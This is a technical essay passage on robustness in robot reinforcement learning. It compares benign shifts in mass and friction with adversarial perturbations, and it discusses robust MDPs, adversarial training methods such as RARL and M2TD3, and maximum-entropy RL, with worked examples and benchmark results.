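Boston Dynamics' *Starting on the Right Foot with Reinforcement Learning* shows how well correction in the field can work. Spot robots work in factories, a nuclear plant and frozen mines, and one customer's inspection route crosses the edge of a liquid-containment area where the floor may be wet or greasy. The older controller already averaged hundreds of hours of walking between falls, but fixing one new kind of fall could make the robot worse somewhere else. The company therefore added a learned policy, trained in more than a million simulations with random stairs, terrain and ground friction. Before release, engineers lowered the simulated friction step by step to find the slipperiest floor the robot could reliably cross. An internal fleet then walked for a combined 2,000 hours a week. When engineers can reproduce a fall in simulation, they add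 it to the training or test set.

Boston Dynamics reports fewer falls as a result, even on very slick surfaces, although it gives no fall rate for the new controller. The process needs a large fleet. At one fall per 300 hours, the internal fleet would produce about seven falls a week to learn from, while a customer whose only robot walks 20 hours a week would wait 15 weeks for one. Retraining also covers only failures that somebody has already seen, so most of the work comes before release.

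Hardware can take even longer to correct. Figure's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* (November 2025) describes humanoid robots that loaded sheet metal at a car plant for more than 1,250 hours. The robots had to place parts to within 5 millimetres, a small fraction of the error that Lee and colleagues measured between two arms of the same model, and Figure built on-site calibration tools to keep them consistent. The forearm failed more often than any other part, and Figure corrected this only in its next robot, by redesigning the wrist electronics.

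Javed and colleagues conclude instead from their experiment that robots should keep learning on their own bodies. This worked in the two games where they tried it, but mistakes there did little harm. While learning, their agent chose a random action one time in 64, or roughly every four seconds, and a mistake lost it a point in a game that restarts by itself. Random actions like these could make a walking robot fall down a staircase.

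Two recent accidents show what a fall can involve, though neither is known to have been caused by a physical shift. In January 2026, a 70 kg humanoid made by XPeng toppled over in a Shenzhen shopping mall. According to Tangermann (2026), in *Chinese Humanoid Robot Does a Demon Twist and Faceplants With a Thud*, a bystander broke its fall and three people had to drag it away. In October, a Unitree H2-X lost part of a leg when it failed a side flip on stage, as Mint's *When humanoid robot fell during Kung Fu China demo* (2026) reports. However, IEEE Spectrum's *It’s Totally Fine for Humanoid Robots to Fall Down* (2023) points out that the humanoids of Agility Robotics and Boston Dynamics can usually get up after a fall and need only simple repairs. That weakens the fourth premise considerably for a robot in an empty warehouse, but it does not make a fall any safer for a person standing underneath.

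Protective reflexes can make learning safer on some machines. When the current in one of the Atari robot's motors exceeds 1,200 milliamperes, the software stops the movement and releases the motor for a millisecond. This works because letting go of a joystick is harmless, but a biped would collapse if it released its knees.

Retraining does not always restore the performance lost to a shift. In *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Interfaces with Large Language Models*, Jaswal, Baghel and Chopra (2026) trained a simulated quadruped to keep its place while being shoved sideways, and it succeeded in 50.3% of episodes. They then doubled the force and trained new policies from scratch, which succeeded in only 17.8%. The new policies used the observations and reward designed for the original shoves, so redesigning those might have helped, but an operator who plans to fix a policy after deployment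 can't be sure that more training will be enough.

Faster correction avoids some of these problems. *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Bandit-Based Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion* also lets the robot choose among finished policies while it works, and the conversion step of Lee and colleagues adjusts within a single lift. Both depend on the shift's first effects being harmless. An arm has time to pull harder if a box rises too slowly, but a robot walking on ice has hardly any time to adjust, because the first evidence of low friction is a foot that is already sliding. An adaptive controller therefore also needs testing before deployment to find out how large a change it can survive before it has adapted.

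## How benign shifts differ from adversarial perturbations

A robot that has passed tests with heavier loads and slicker floors may still fail under deliberate interference of the same size. Disturbances of equal size can do very different amounts of damage, depending on how they relate to one another and to the policy's actions.

Suppose a policy is trained to push a 1 kg cart along a frictionless track with 10 N for 0.01 seconds at a time. Each push adds 0.1 metres per second to the cart's speed. If the cart weighs 1.2 kg instead, each push adds only 0.083 metres per second, an error of 0.017. After 100 pushes in one direction from rest, the heavier cart moves at 8.33 metres per second instead of 10, an accumulated error of 1.67.

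If the errors have the same size but an independent, random sign at each step, like electrical noise in the motor, most of them cancel. The sum of n such errors is typically about √n times the size of one error. After 100 steps that is 0.17 metres per second, a tenth of the effect of the extra mass.

The extra mass causes an error proportional to the push. The cart gains a sixth less speed than it would at 1 kg, whichever way the policy pushes, and there is no error when it doesn't push. This consistency makes the errors accumulate, but it also makes them easy to detect. One push of known strength and the resulting change in speed are enough to calculate the mass, and the answer holds for every later push. Past random errors, by contrast, don't help predict the next one.

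An opponent who watches the system can time the errors to do more damage than steady or random ones. The policy for the 1 kg pendulum described earlier applied 15 N·m per radian of lean, with a damping of 4. If the damping is only 0.5, the rod sways several times before it settles. A steady disturbance of 0.2 N·m then tilts it by 2.2 degrees once the swaying stops. If the same torque takes a random sign every hundredth of a second, the rod typically strays by about half a degree. But if an opponent reverses the torque at the end of every swing, about every 1.4 seconds, the sway builds up to almost 13 degrees.

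A constant disturbance produces a steady tilt of 2.2 degrees with either amount of damping, so testing with one can't distinguish the two policies. Testing with the timed torque can, because with a damping of 4 the rod hardly sways and the opponent gains almost nothing by reversing the torque.

### Selection and what follows from it

| | Benign shift in mass or friction | Adversarial perturbation |
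|---|---|---|
| Who selects it | Nobody selects it for its effect on the policy | A person or a search procedure |
| What the selector knows | There is no selector | Anything from past results to the current state and action |
| Where it enters | The dynamics | Any part, often the observations, the actions or outside forces |
| How it varies over time | Constant, drifting, or sudden at a boundary such as the edge of an ice patch | Often at every step, in response to the policy |
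| How large it is | As large as the place of use produces | As large as a chosen limit allows, usually a small one |
| Which performance matters | The average over likely conditions, plus rare severe failures | The worst |

Benign shifts are often larger than adversarial perturbations. A cold start, for example, changes a joint's friction far more than Pan and colleagues let their attacks change a robot's masses. A small adversarial change can have a large effect because the attacker chooses its direction and timing.

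Attackers also differ in how much they know when they act. Grand-Clément distinguishes three levels of knowledge for an opponent that controls the dynamics. The opponent may choose after seeing both the current state and the policy's action, after seeing only the state, or before seeing either. The less it sees, the fewer options it has. Weather falls below all three levels because it doesn't respond even to the robot's past behaviour.

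Average performance is a sensible measure for benign shifts because an engineer can weight each shift, such as ice, by how often it occurs. An opponent's choices change with the policy, so they have no fixed frequency to use as a weight.

### The robust Markov decision process

The standard mathematical way to plan for the worst is the robust Markov decision process. It replaces the single dynamics p of an ordinary Markov decision process with an uncertainty set 𝒫, which contains all the dynamics that the policy should be able to handle. The aim is to find the policy with the highest worst return:

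max over π of [ min over p in 𝒫 of R(π, p) ]

Grand-Clément explains that one can read this as a game in which the first player commits to a policy, and then an opponent, sometimes called Nature, picks the dynamics in the set that give this policy its lowest return. The formula treats every shift, including a benign one, as if somebody had selected it, though real nature doesn't choose this way.

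In return, the engineer gets a guarantee that if the real dynamics are in 𝒫, the policy's return is at least the minimum in the formula. The engineer can build 𝒫 from data, for example by including all transition probabilities within some margin of the measured ones. If 𝒫 has a 95% chance of containing the true dynamics, the guarantee holds with at least 95% probability. For physical constants, 𝒫 contains one p for each value of z in a chosen range, such as every cart mass from 1 to 1.2 kg.

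A range of masses doesn't yet settle how often the opponent may change the mass. Suppose the policy pushes the cart forward 50 times and then backward 50 times, in order to move it 2.5 metres and stop. The result depends heavily on the opponent's freedom, even though the mass always stays between 1 and 1.2 kg:

| How the mass varies | Speed after the last push |
|---|---|
| An opponent fixes it for the whole episode | 0 m/s |
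| It is 1 kg or 1.2 kg at random at each step | typically 0.08 m/s |
| An opponent may change it by up to 2 grams per step | up to about 0.4 m/s |
| An opponent picks it afresh at each step | up to 0.83 m/s |

A fixed extra mass can't leave the cart moving, because it slows the braking exactly as much as it slowed the acceleration. The cart only stops up to 0.42 metres short. The free opponent makes the cart weigh 1 kg during the forward pushes and 1.2 kg during the backward ones, so the brakes are too weak for the speed. (This policy follows a fixed schedule. One that measured the cart's speed could correct most of these errors.)

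A guarantee against the free opponent also covers a fixed mass, because keeping the mass constant is one of the things that the free opponent may do. For any policy, therefore,

worst return with free choice ≤ worst return with slow change ≤ worst return with fixed z

provided that the slow opponent may also choose the starting value.

### Rectangularity

The free opponent is unrealistic for a cart, but it makes the mathematics much easier. For a general uncertainty set, even finding the worst return of one given policy can be NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently in every case. The difficulty goes away if the set is rectangular. This means that the opponent can choose the next-state probabilities for each state and action separately, without regard to its choices elsewhere:

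𝒫 = 𝒫(s₁, a₁) × 𝒫(s₁, a₂) × 𝒫(s₂, a₁) × …

The name comes from the fact that in a rectangle any permitted x goes with any permitted y. (A weaker version separates only the states, and the opponent must choose for all actions in a state together.) An algorithm can then find the best guaranteed return v(s) from each state by repeating a calculation that looks only one step ahead:

v(s) = max over a of [ min over p in 𝒫(s, a) of E( r + γ·v(s′) ) ]

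Physical constants break the rectangularity condition. A cart that weighs 1.2 kg at one speed weighs 1.2 kg at every speed, so its behaviour in one state fixes its behaviour in all the others. The MuJoCo benchmarks with variable mass and friction are not rectangular either, as *Solving robust MDPs as a sequence of static RL problems* notes. To make an uncertainty set like these rectangular, one has to add impossible objects, such as a cart that is light when pushed forward and heavy when pushed back.

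Iyengar's *Robust Dynamic Programming* (2005) is the usual source for the distinction between static and dynamic models of uncertainty. In the static model, an opponent picks the dynamics once, while in the dynamic model it may pick again at every step. According to the summary in *Solving robust MDPs as a sequence of static RL problems*, Iyengar proved that the two models give the same worst return if the set is rectangular and the policy is stationary, meaning that its action depends only on the current state. Because such a policy responds the same way every time it returns to a state, the opponent's most harmful choice there is also the same every time, and the opponent gains nothing by varying it.

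The freest opponent may still be worse than a fixed mass. Grand-Clément's version of the theorem states that the worst case within the enlarged, rectangular set is constant over time, but that worst case can still assign a different mass to each state and action. In the cart example, the free opponent always uses 1 kg forward and 1.2 kg backward, and no single mass has the same effect.

Some benign shifts do depend on the state. For example, friction on a partly frozen road depends on where the car is. *Combining Pessimism with Optimism for Robust and Efficient Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Curi, Bogunovic and Krause, 2021) represents an icy road as an opponent that responds to the state. It treats a fixed unknown parameter as a special case in which the opponent ignores the state, so in this framework a policy that must tolerate a heavier load faces a very weak opponent.

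Fixed masses and an opponent that sees the state need different tests. For the masses, Curi and colleagues ran each policy at a series of values. For the opponent, they froze each policy and trained a new opponent against it for 200 episodes. Two of the methods had learned to balance an inverted pendulum while an opponent disturbed it, but their policies failed against the new opponent.

Even an icy road is milder than an unconstrained adversary, because the ice stays in place, while the adversary could put it under the robot's foot whenever the robot leans furthest.

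### The cost of preparing for the freest opponent

A policy that guards against impossible sequences may earn a lower return in the conditions that do occur. The loss is easy to calculate in one of Grand-Clément's examples. At every second step, an agent chooses between two actions without knowing which one leads to a reward of 1 and which leads to no reward.

If the correct one of two actions never changes, the agent can guess once, learn from the result and be right from then on. With a discount factor of 0.99, its expected return is 49.3, just below the maximum of 49.7. If an opponent may swap the two actions before every choice, past results don't help, and the agent can do no better than choose at random, for an expected return of 24.9. An agent that chooses at random to guard against this opponent gets 24.9 even if the actions are never swapped.

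The loss is so large here because the agent gives up learning from experience. A heavier load is like the version in which the answer never changes, because a policy with some memory can work out the mass from the robot's first movements.

Zouitine and colleagues measured how much caution reduces performance on five simulated robots: Ant, HalfCheetah, Hopper, Walker and a humanoid that has to stand up. Three constants of each robot could vary within the very wide ranges described earlier. The comparison included M2TD3, which trains a policy against an opponent that may choose new values for the constants at every step. It also included TC-M2TD3 ("TC" for time-constrained), a modified version whose opponent can change a constant by at most 0.001 of its range per step, the speed limit described earlier. They ran each method ten times, for five million training steps each time.

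The experimenters then froze the policies and tested each one on the grid of 1000 fixed combinations described earlier. They also trained a new slow opponent against each policy for another five million steps. The scores below are averages over the five robots, on the same relative scale as before (0 for an ordinary policy, 1 for M2TD3).

| Training | Average over fixed values | Worst fixed values | New slow opponent |
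|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (one set of values) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Random values (domain randomization) | 1.68 | 0.52 | 1.47 |
| Free opponent (M2TD3) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Slow opponent (TC-M2TD3) | 2.91 | 1.02 | 2.90 |
| Slow opponent, with the policy told the values | 3.12 | 0.39 | 3.07 |

Limiting the opponent's speed almost tripled the gain in average return over an ordinary policy. The scores at the worst fixed values were nearly equal, at 1.02 and 1.00, with standard deviations of 0.68 and 1.01. On HalfCheetah, the slow opponent produced the better policy by both measures. Its average return was 8468, compared with 4001 for M2TD3, and its worst return was 3287, compared with 2032.

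Ant is the exception. M2TD3's worst return was 2323, compared with −271 for the policy trained against the slow opponent, although that policy had a higher average (7367 compared with 5577). M2TD3 therefore did protect Ant in the worst case, but over a range that includes lopsided bodies no real load would produce. An engineer who expects only ordinary loads has little reason to give up average return for that protection.

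The speed limit may not explain the whole difference between the two methods, because Zouitine and colleagues also simplified how M2TD3 searches for harmful values when they built their version. Both methods need a simulator in which the experimenter can set the varying constants, so neither prepares a policy for a change that nobody thought to include.

Against the slow opponent, the TC-M2TD3 policy for Ant earned 7181, only 3% less than its average over fixed values and far more than the −271 it earned at the worst fixed values. In the definition that Zouitine and colleagues use, the starting values of the constants are given, and the opponent can move away from them only slowly. Their "worst case" under slow change is therefore much closer to an average case. An opponent that could choose the starting values could start at the worst ones and leave them there.

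They also prove a limit on how much slow change can matter. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, a policy's worst-case return changes per step by at most

γ·L_P/(1 − γ)² + L_r/(1 − γ)

where L_P and L_r are the largest changes per step in the transition probabilities and the rewards. With γ at 0.99, the multiplier of L_P is 9900, while the return itself can't exceed 100. The limit is therefore informative only as long as the transition probabilities have changed by less than about 0.01 in total. In a deterministic simulator it is hardly ever informative, because any change of mass that moves the next state at all counts as the largest possible change, 2.

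*Solving robust MDPs as a sequence of static RL problems* drops the changing opponent. Its method finds the fixed values at which the current policy does worst, trains a specialist policy for them, adds the specialist to a collection and repeats. At each moment, the robot follows the specialist whose predicted return is lowest. Over eleven benchmark tasks, the method scored 1.88 in the worst fixed environment, compared with 1 for M2TD3 and 0.70 for domain randomization on the same kind of scale. Its average return was also far higher than that of M2TD3, which did worse on average than an ordinary policy in three of the eleven tasks.

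The comparison is confounded because the method uses a different learning algorithm, several neural networks instead of one, and a policy trained with domain randomization as a fallback. It also did poorly on Ant. Still, it achieved high worst-case returns on most tasks after training only with masses that stay constant within an episode, as they do with a fixed load.

### Random pushes and selected pushes on a four-legged robot

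In these benchmarks the opponent controls physical constants. An opponent that applies outside forces has more freedom to choose when to act, and the gap between random and selected disturbances can then be extreme. *Rethinking Robustness Assessment* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compared random and selected disturbances on a simulated ANYmal, a four-legged robot. A simple policy walked the robot over flat ground at 0.4 metres per second while horizontal forces of up to 100 N along each axis pushed its body.

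They first ran four standard tests:

- a constant push of random strength and direction
- a new random push every two seconds
- a push of maximum strength in a new random direction every two seconds
- a single random impact lasting 0.2 seconds

None of these disturbances caused a fall in 1000 trials. An opponent trained by reinforcement learning, with the same force limit and the same observations as the walking policy, made the robot fall every time.

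The opponent could observe the robot's motion and change the force at every control step, whereas the standard tests changed it every two seconds without observing the robot. The experiment doesn't fully separate the effects of these two advantages. Changing the force more often would probably not have been enough by itself, since rapid random pushes largely cancel out, as they did on the cart.

A contest with people supports this reading. Shi and colleagues gave 100 volunteers with a background in robotics five minutes each to topple the simulated robot using joysticks that controlled the pushes and part of the steering. Only three succeeded, taking an average of 4 to 11.5 seconds per fall. An opponent trained for the same task needed 1.4 seconds while limited to five changes per second and without access to the robot's joint readings.

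Zero falls in 1000 trials is also weaker evidence of safety than it sounds, because the true rate could still be up to about 3 falls per 1000 trials at the 95% confidence level. At that rate, a robot that is pushed this way many times a day could fall every few weeks or even every few days.

A similar policy trained with random pushes of up to 100 N withstood stronger attacks than one trained without them, but a learned opponent could still topple it using forces within the same 100 N limit.

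### How realistic the opponent was

Shi and colleagues wanted disturbances that a robot could meet in the field. They note that applying a force of 10,000 N to a 50 kg robot would reveal nothing useful. For their main experiment they used a much stronger policy, which had been used in the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a competition for robots in tunnels and caves. The opponent could disturb the robot's estimate of its orientation by up to 3 degrees, the steering commands by up to 0.5 metres or radians per second, and each foot by up to 15 N along each axis. None of these values could change by more than a tenth of its maximum in 0.02 seconds. The training also favoured smooth disturbances, because an unrestricted opponent tends to jump between extremes, which real sensor errors don't do.

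Measurements give the 3-degree limit some support. When the real robot crossed a flat indoor floor, motion capture showed peak errors of almost 3 degrees in the robot's orientation estimate. The experimenters did not perturb the joint sensor readings because the errors in those readings are negligible.

The hardware test used only orientation errors and steering commands, because the simulated forces couldn't be reproduced accurately on the real robot. With orientation errors of up to 2 degrees, the robot stayed on its feet both in simulation and in reality. With errors of up to 3 degrees, it lost its balance in both, and an early stop protected the hardware. The weakness was therefore in the policy and not an artefact of the simulator.

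These limits make each disturbance plausible in size and speed, but not necessarily the whole sequence. Orientation errors of 3 degrees happen, but an error that rises and falls in step with the robot's movements, while the steering commands change in a matching pattern, is much less likely. Within the limits, the opponent could topple the robot only by combining at least two types of disturbance. Shi and colleagues reply that well-developed controllers often do fail from several causes at once, and they consider the risk in operation non-negligible. They may be right, but the experiment doesn't estimate how often such a combination would occur by chance.

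Shi and colleagues also showed a limitation of the robust Markov decision process as a safety tool. It defines the worst case as the lowest return, so they tried an opponent that minimized the walking policy's reward. The robot followed its commands badly and used more torque, but it didn't fall, because a fall gave a reward of zero, which was higher than the negative reward for walking badly. An engineer who cares about falls therefore has to search for them directly.

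### Searching for the worst plausible case

A floor that an engineer picks because the robot falls on it is an adversarial test, even though rain could produce exactly the same floor. How far such a search erases the distinction between benign shifts and adversarial perturbations depends on how many separate choices it makes.

If the 1000 fixed combinations in the grid tested above were equally likely, a robot would meet the worst one once in 1000 deployments on average, so a search for the worst combination finds conditions that a deployed robot could face. An opponent that picks one of the same 1000 combinations at each of 100 steps can choose from 10³⁰⁰ sequences, and the one it finds will almost certainly never occur by chance. Many other sequences may also be harmful, so the overall risk can be much higher than the risk from any single sequence. Engineers need random trials or records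 from real use to estimate that overall risk, because the search can only show that a harmful sequence exists.

A test report should keep results from searches for failures separate from results of random trials. If an engineer adds 50 failures found by a search to 950 successes in random trials, the resulting 95% success rate does not estimate how often the policy succeeds under any distribution of conditions.

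A search supports stronger conclusions when the policy passes. If the search found the worst case in a set and the result is acceptable, then the result of every benign shift in that set is acceptable too. The conclusion doesn't extend to shifts outside the set. For example, the opponent of the simple ANYmal policy could push only horizontally. A 10 kg load presses downward with about 98 N, almost the same force, but no sequence of horizontal pushes reproduces it, so a policy that withstood every such push might still fail under the load.

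A policy that fails under an adversarial sequence may still be adequate for ordinary use, and retraining it to survive that sequence may lower its return in ordinary conditions, as happened with M2TD3. Before retraining, the engineer can check whether any physical mechanism could produce the sequence.

A benign shift can sometimes produce forces that are timed like an adversary's. A half-full water tank on a robot's back sloshes at its own frequency. The robot's steps set the water moving, and the water pushes back in time with the gait, much like an opponent that reverses the torque at the end of every swing. The shift is benign because nobody chose the timing, but a test with a solid load of the same weight would miss it. A more useful search would vary the tank's size and water level, which a customer could set, and let the simulated physics determine the timing of the pushes.

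## Whether training against an adversary gives tolerance of benign shifts

An engineer can also train a policy against an adversary, hoping that learning to withstand the adversary's disturbances will help it cope with ordinary ones. Pinto and colleagues proposed this in 2017 for changes in mass and friction. They reasoned that a wrong constant in the simulator affects a robot much as an extra force would, so a policy that withstands whatever forces an adversary applies should also withstand a heavier body or a slicker floor. Engineers would then not need to list in advance which constants might change.

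For mass, the comparison with a force is close. A compact load of mass Δm on the torso acts on the robot like the force

F = Δm·(g − a)

where g is the acceleration due to gravity and a is the acceleration of the torso at that point, both with their directions. A 1 kg load on a motionless torso pulls down with 9.8 N. If the torso accelerates upwards at 10 m/s², the load pulls down with almost 20 N. An adversary that can push that hard on the torso, with the right timing, can imitate the load.

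### Training against forces

The method, robust adversarial reinforcement learning (RARL), trains two policies in turn:

1. Freeze the adversary. The robot practises while the adversary pushes it, and the algorithm adjusts the robot's policy to earn more reward.
2. Freeze the robot's policy. The adversary receives the robot's reward with the sign reversed, so the algorithm adjusts the adversary to push more harmfully.
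3. Repeat both steps, 500 times for most robots.

The adversary has to keep learning, because the robot's policy could otherwise learn to counter only one fixed pattern of pushes. If the adversary can apply no force, the method reduces to ordinary training, and if it can apply too much, the robot can never succeed and learning becomes unstable.

Pinto and colleagues let the adversary push on the pole of an inverted pendulum, on the torso and both feet of HalfCheetah, and only on the feet of Hopper and Walker2d. They trained 50 policies per task from different random starts, then tested them without the adversary at torso masses and friction coefficients that differed from those in training. Their graphs show that their adversarial method, RARL, had higher average returns than ordinary training when either mass or friction changed. On Hopper and HalfCheetah, it also had higher returns for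 most combinations of changed mass and friction.

Part of that advantage may not be tolerance, because RARL policies also had higher average returns in the nominal environment, where nothing had changed. The best RARL policy earned 7% more than the best ordinary one on HalfCheetah and 8% more on Walker2d. A policy that starts with a higher return will still have a higher return after the mass changes, even if it loses the same share as the ordinary policy. On Hopper the best policies were about equal (3590 and 3614), but across all 50 policies, RARL's returns were higher on average and varied less. Some of that difference probably comes from ordinary training runs that never learned to hop well.

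### Training against small shifts of the state

Stanton and colleagues moved the adversary from the simulated world into the calculation that rates the robot's actions. They started from soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm that trains two kinds of network. The actor is the policy, which picks actions partly at random. The critic, Q(s, a), estimates the return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. SAC stores past steps and learns from samples of them.

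Their adversarial version processes a stored step (s, a, r, s′) as follows. The adversary multiplies the state and action by a matrix to get a shift δ of the next state. If δ is longer than exp(−5), about 0.0067, the algorithm shortens it to that length, so every shift stays within a small ball. The policy then picks an action a′ for the shifted state s′ + δ. Three losses, each of which the algorithm tries to make small, drive the learning:

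| Network | Loss |
|---|---|
| Critic | [ Q(s, a) − r − γ·Q̂(s′ + δ, a′) ]² |
| Policy | −Q(s, a) + α·log π(a given s) |
| Adversary | Q(s′ + δ, a′) |

Q̂ is a slowly updated copy of the critic. The critic's loss pulls its estimate towards the reward plus the value of the shifted next state. The policy's loss favours actions with high critic estimates, and the α term rewards randomness. The adversary's loss favours shifts towards low-value states.

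As the losses are written, the shift does not disturb the simulated robot. It only lowers the critic's value estimates for actions that lead close to failure. If a landing leaves the hopper near its tipping point, a tiny shift of the state greatly reduces the return, so the critic assigns that landing a lower value and the policy learns to avoid it. The penalty also accumulates, because the value of the next state already includes the effects of the shifts expected after it.

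A policy trained against a single adversary can cycle with it through the same behaviours, as each loses the ability to counter what the other did earlier. Stanton and colleagues therefore trained two adversaries and picked one at random at the start of each episode.

They compared this method with ordinary SAC and with a version that replaces the adversary's shift with random noise. They trained each method on Hopper, Walker2d, Ant, HalfCheetah and Humanoid for three million steps, with ten random seeds and the same settings for every robot. They then froze the policies and tested them under the changes of mass and friction described earlier, one at a time. Training had included neither change.

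On Hopper, Walker2d and Ant, adversarial training kept returns high over a wider range of both masses and friction values. It lowered nominal return little or not at all, and returns varied less between seeds. On HalfCheetah and Humanoid, it gave no improvement, and changing the ball's radius didn't help. Stanton and colleagues suggest choosing the largest radius that barely lowers the nominal return, which an engineer can check during training. On HalfCheetah and Humanoid, that rule produces a policy much like the ordinary one.

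It isn't clear why these two robots differ. One possible reason is that a HalfCheetah episode continues after a fall, so a small shift of the state may do little harm there. But that wouldn't explain why the method also failed on Humanoid, where a fall ends the episode. Pinto and colleagues found an advantage on HalfCheetah with an adversary that applied forces, but they also used a different training algorithm and a different change of mass.

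### Why a simpler adversary did better

A matrix is a crude adversary, with only 154 entries for the hopper's eleven observed numbers and three torques. A more direct attack would calculate, for each state, the direction in which the critic's estimate falls fastest, and shift the state that way. Such attacks are standard in research on image classifiers.

Stanton and colleagues also tested the direct attack, and the linear adversary gave a larger area under the robustness curve across the tasks and shifts. They conjecture that the direct attack does worse because the critic's estimates are biased. The critic's steepest direction may point to states where its estimate is wrong rather than states that are bad for the robot, in which case the policy would be training against the critic's errors.

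Another possible reason is that a linear adversary resembles a change of mass. In the earlier example, the same action always adds a sixth less speed to a 1.2 kg cart than to the 1 kg cart used in training, so a matrix that multiplies the action by the right constant reproduces the difference exactly. An attack that calculates a new direction for each state doesn't alter the action in the same way each time.

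The size of the ball then determines which masses the adversary can imitate. Stanton and colleagues normalise the state variables, so the radius is probably a fraction of each variable's standard deviation. If the cart's speed has a standard deviation of 3 metres per second, the adversary can change the speed by 0.02 metres per second at each step. That is enough to imitate the 1.2 kg cart, whose speed falls short by 0.017 per push, but not a 1.5 kg cart, whose speed falls short by 0.033.

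### When the tolerance should carry over

If an adversary can reproduce the effects of added mass or lower friction within its limit, the robust Markov decision process guarantees that the policy's return under those changes will be no lower than its return against the worst adversary. This helps only if that worst-case return is acceptable. Training must also have found an adversary close to the worst, because performing well against a weaker one doesn't provide this guarantee.

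The carry-over is less certain when the adversary can't imitate the change, as with friction. The hopper in the earlier example pushes off with 300 N and needs 150 N of grip, so it slips at a friction coefficient of 0.45. The standard coefficient of 2.0 provides up to 600 N of grip. To make the hopper slip there, an adversary would have to add more than 450 N sideways, three times the robot's weight, or pull the foot upwards with about 230 N. Training against an adversary that can push with only a few newtons therefore doesn't expose the policy to conditions like ice.

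Shifting the state avoids this problem because it can move the foot without overcoming the floor's grip. But slipping begins at a threshold, which a linear adversary can't reproduce. It can make the foot drift a little at every step, but it can't make the foot hold firm for most of the stride and then slip.

Tolerance can also carry over when the adversary does not imitate the benign shift, if the same behaviour protects against both. A steady push of 0.2 N·m tilts the earlier pendulum by 2.2 degrees under the policy that applies 15 N·m per radian of lean, but by only 0.6 degrees under the one that applies 30. Training against pushes therefore favours the stiffer policy, which also tolerates a much heavier rod. Something like this may explain Pinto and colleagues' results on Hopper, where the adversary pushed only on the foot. While the foot is on the ground, a downward push on it goes into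 the floor and does not load the leg as a heavier torso would.

The same kind of habit can do harm under a different shift. Suppose a hopper learns to resist pushes by slanting its leg up to 35 degrees from the vertical instead of 27. It then needs a friction coefficient of 0.7 instead of 0.5 to avoid slipping, so it falls on wet floors that the ordinary policy could cross.

### Weak results in later comparisons

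Researchers who later tested RARL beside newer methods found much less benefit. In *RRLS*, its average return was below that of ordinary training on most robots. *Solving robust MDPs as a sequence of static RL problems* lists these scores in the worst environment, averaged over ten training runs:

| Robot and number of varying constants | RARL | Domain randomization | M2TD3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, 2 | −1.77 | 1.64 | 4.13 |
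| Ant, 3 | −2.38 | −0.32 | 0.10 |
| HalfCheetah, 2 | −0.70 | 2.12 | 2.61 |
| HalfCheetah, 3 | −0.81 | 1.09 | 0.93 |
| Hopper, 2 | 3.34 | 4.68 | 5.33 |

The units may differ between robots, so only scores in the same row are comparable. RARL is last in every row.

However, these scores don't test the 2017 hypothesis. *Max-Min Off-Policy Actor-Critic Method Focusing on Worst-Case Robustness to Model Misspecification* (Tanabe, Fukuchi and colleagues, 2022) introduced M2TD3 and compared it with an adapted RARL whose adversary sets the physical constants instead of applying forces. Later benchmarks use the same adaptation. The original question was whether training against forces prepares a policy for a change of mass, but the adapted adversary changes the mass directly, so the policy trains on the same constants that the test varies.

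The adapted version is also at a disadvantage because its critic doesn't receive the constants as an input. When the adversary switches from a light body to a heavy one, the same state and action lead to a different return, and the critic can only average over the bodies used recently in training. M2TD3 gives its critic the constants, so the critic can learn a separate value for each body. M2TD3 also keeps several candidates for the worst constants, since a policy trained against only one may perform well under those constants but poorly under others.

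### Adversarial training for altered images

Evidence from policies that play Atari games from the screen suggests that adversarial training can even reduce tolerance of benign shifts. Korkmaz (2023), in *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness*, examined two training methods, SA-DDQN and RADIAL, which teach a policy to keep its choice of action when an attacker slightly alters the pixels. Korkmaz then changed the images in ways that didn't depend on the policy, such as adjusting the brightness, blurring them or rotating them slightly.

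Under larger brightness changes, an adversarially trained policy lost nearly all of its score at settings where the ordinary policy lost almost nothing. Graphs show that ordinary training also did better over wide ranges of contrast, rotation and compression artefacts. Korkmaz's explanation is that attacks on pixels mostly add fine detail, so a policy hardened against them can remain sensitive to changes that affect broad areas of the image.

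The results at fixed settings are more mixed. With blurred images in the game BankHeist, the SA-DDQN policy lost 0.3% of its score and the ordinary policy lost 98%. Most of the other fixed settings can't show which policy is more tolerant, because they reduced all the policies to nearly the minimum score. This happened because Korkmaz had taken them from an earlier test in which they already ruined the ordinary policies' scores.

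All of these changes affect observations, not the dynamics, so Korkmaz's result doesn't show that a robot trained against pushes will cope worse with a load. The explanation for the failure with ice also fits this result, because an attacker that can change each pixel only slightly can't imitate a much brighter screen.

### Robustness from randomness alone

Stanton and colleagues' baseline may already have been more tolerant than an ordinary policy. SAC belongs to a family called maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, which maximises

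J = E[ sum over steps of ( r + α·H ) ]

H, the entropy of the policy's choice in the current state, measures how random that choice is, and α sets the weight of entropy relative to reward. A policy trained this way disturbs itself with its own random actions, which Eysenbach (2021), in a companion article to the research paper below, describes as practice in recovering from disturbances. The training also leads the policy to learn several ways of doing a task, so one may still work when another fails.

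Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, turned this intuition into a theorem. For an episode of T steps with positive rewards, it states that

min over p̃ in 𝒫̃ of J(π; p̃, r) ≥ exp( J(π; p, r̄) + log T )

The left-hand side is the policy's score, including its bonus for randomness, under the worst dynamics p̃ in a set 𝒫̃. The right-hand side is a score that the policy can earn under the training dynamics p, so training that raises it also raises a guaranteed minimum for the left-hand side. The limit on how far dynamics in 𝒫̃ may differ from p is at least T times the policy's average entropy, so the guarantee covers a larger set when the policy is more random.

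The theorem has conditions that matter for changes of mass. Its right-hand side uses an altered reward r̄, which is (1/T)·log r plus the entropy of the next state. The logarithm makes very low rewards count heavily, so a policy trained on r̄ is more cautious than one trained on r, the reward SAC normally uses.

The set also leaves out the simplest model of a heavier body, in which extra mass changes the predictable part of the next state but not the noise. Eysenbach and Levine work through an example in which the next state is a predictable value plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1. The adversary may move the predictable value by β if it also raises the standard deviation to √2. This requires a budget of ½β² + 5.65, so a budget of 7.65 allows a move of up to 2 units. If the noise stays the same, no finite budget allows any move, so the guarantee doesn't cover the heavier body.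 The theorem also assumes that transitions are noisy, and MuJoCo's have no noise.

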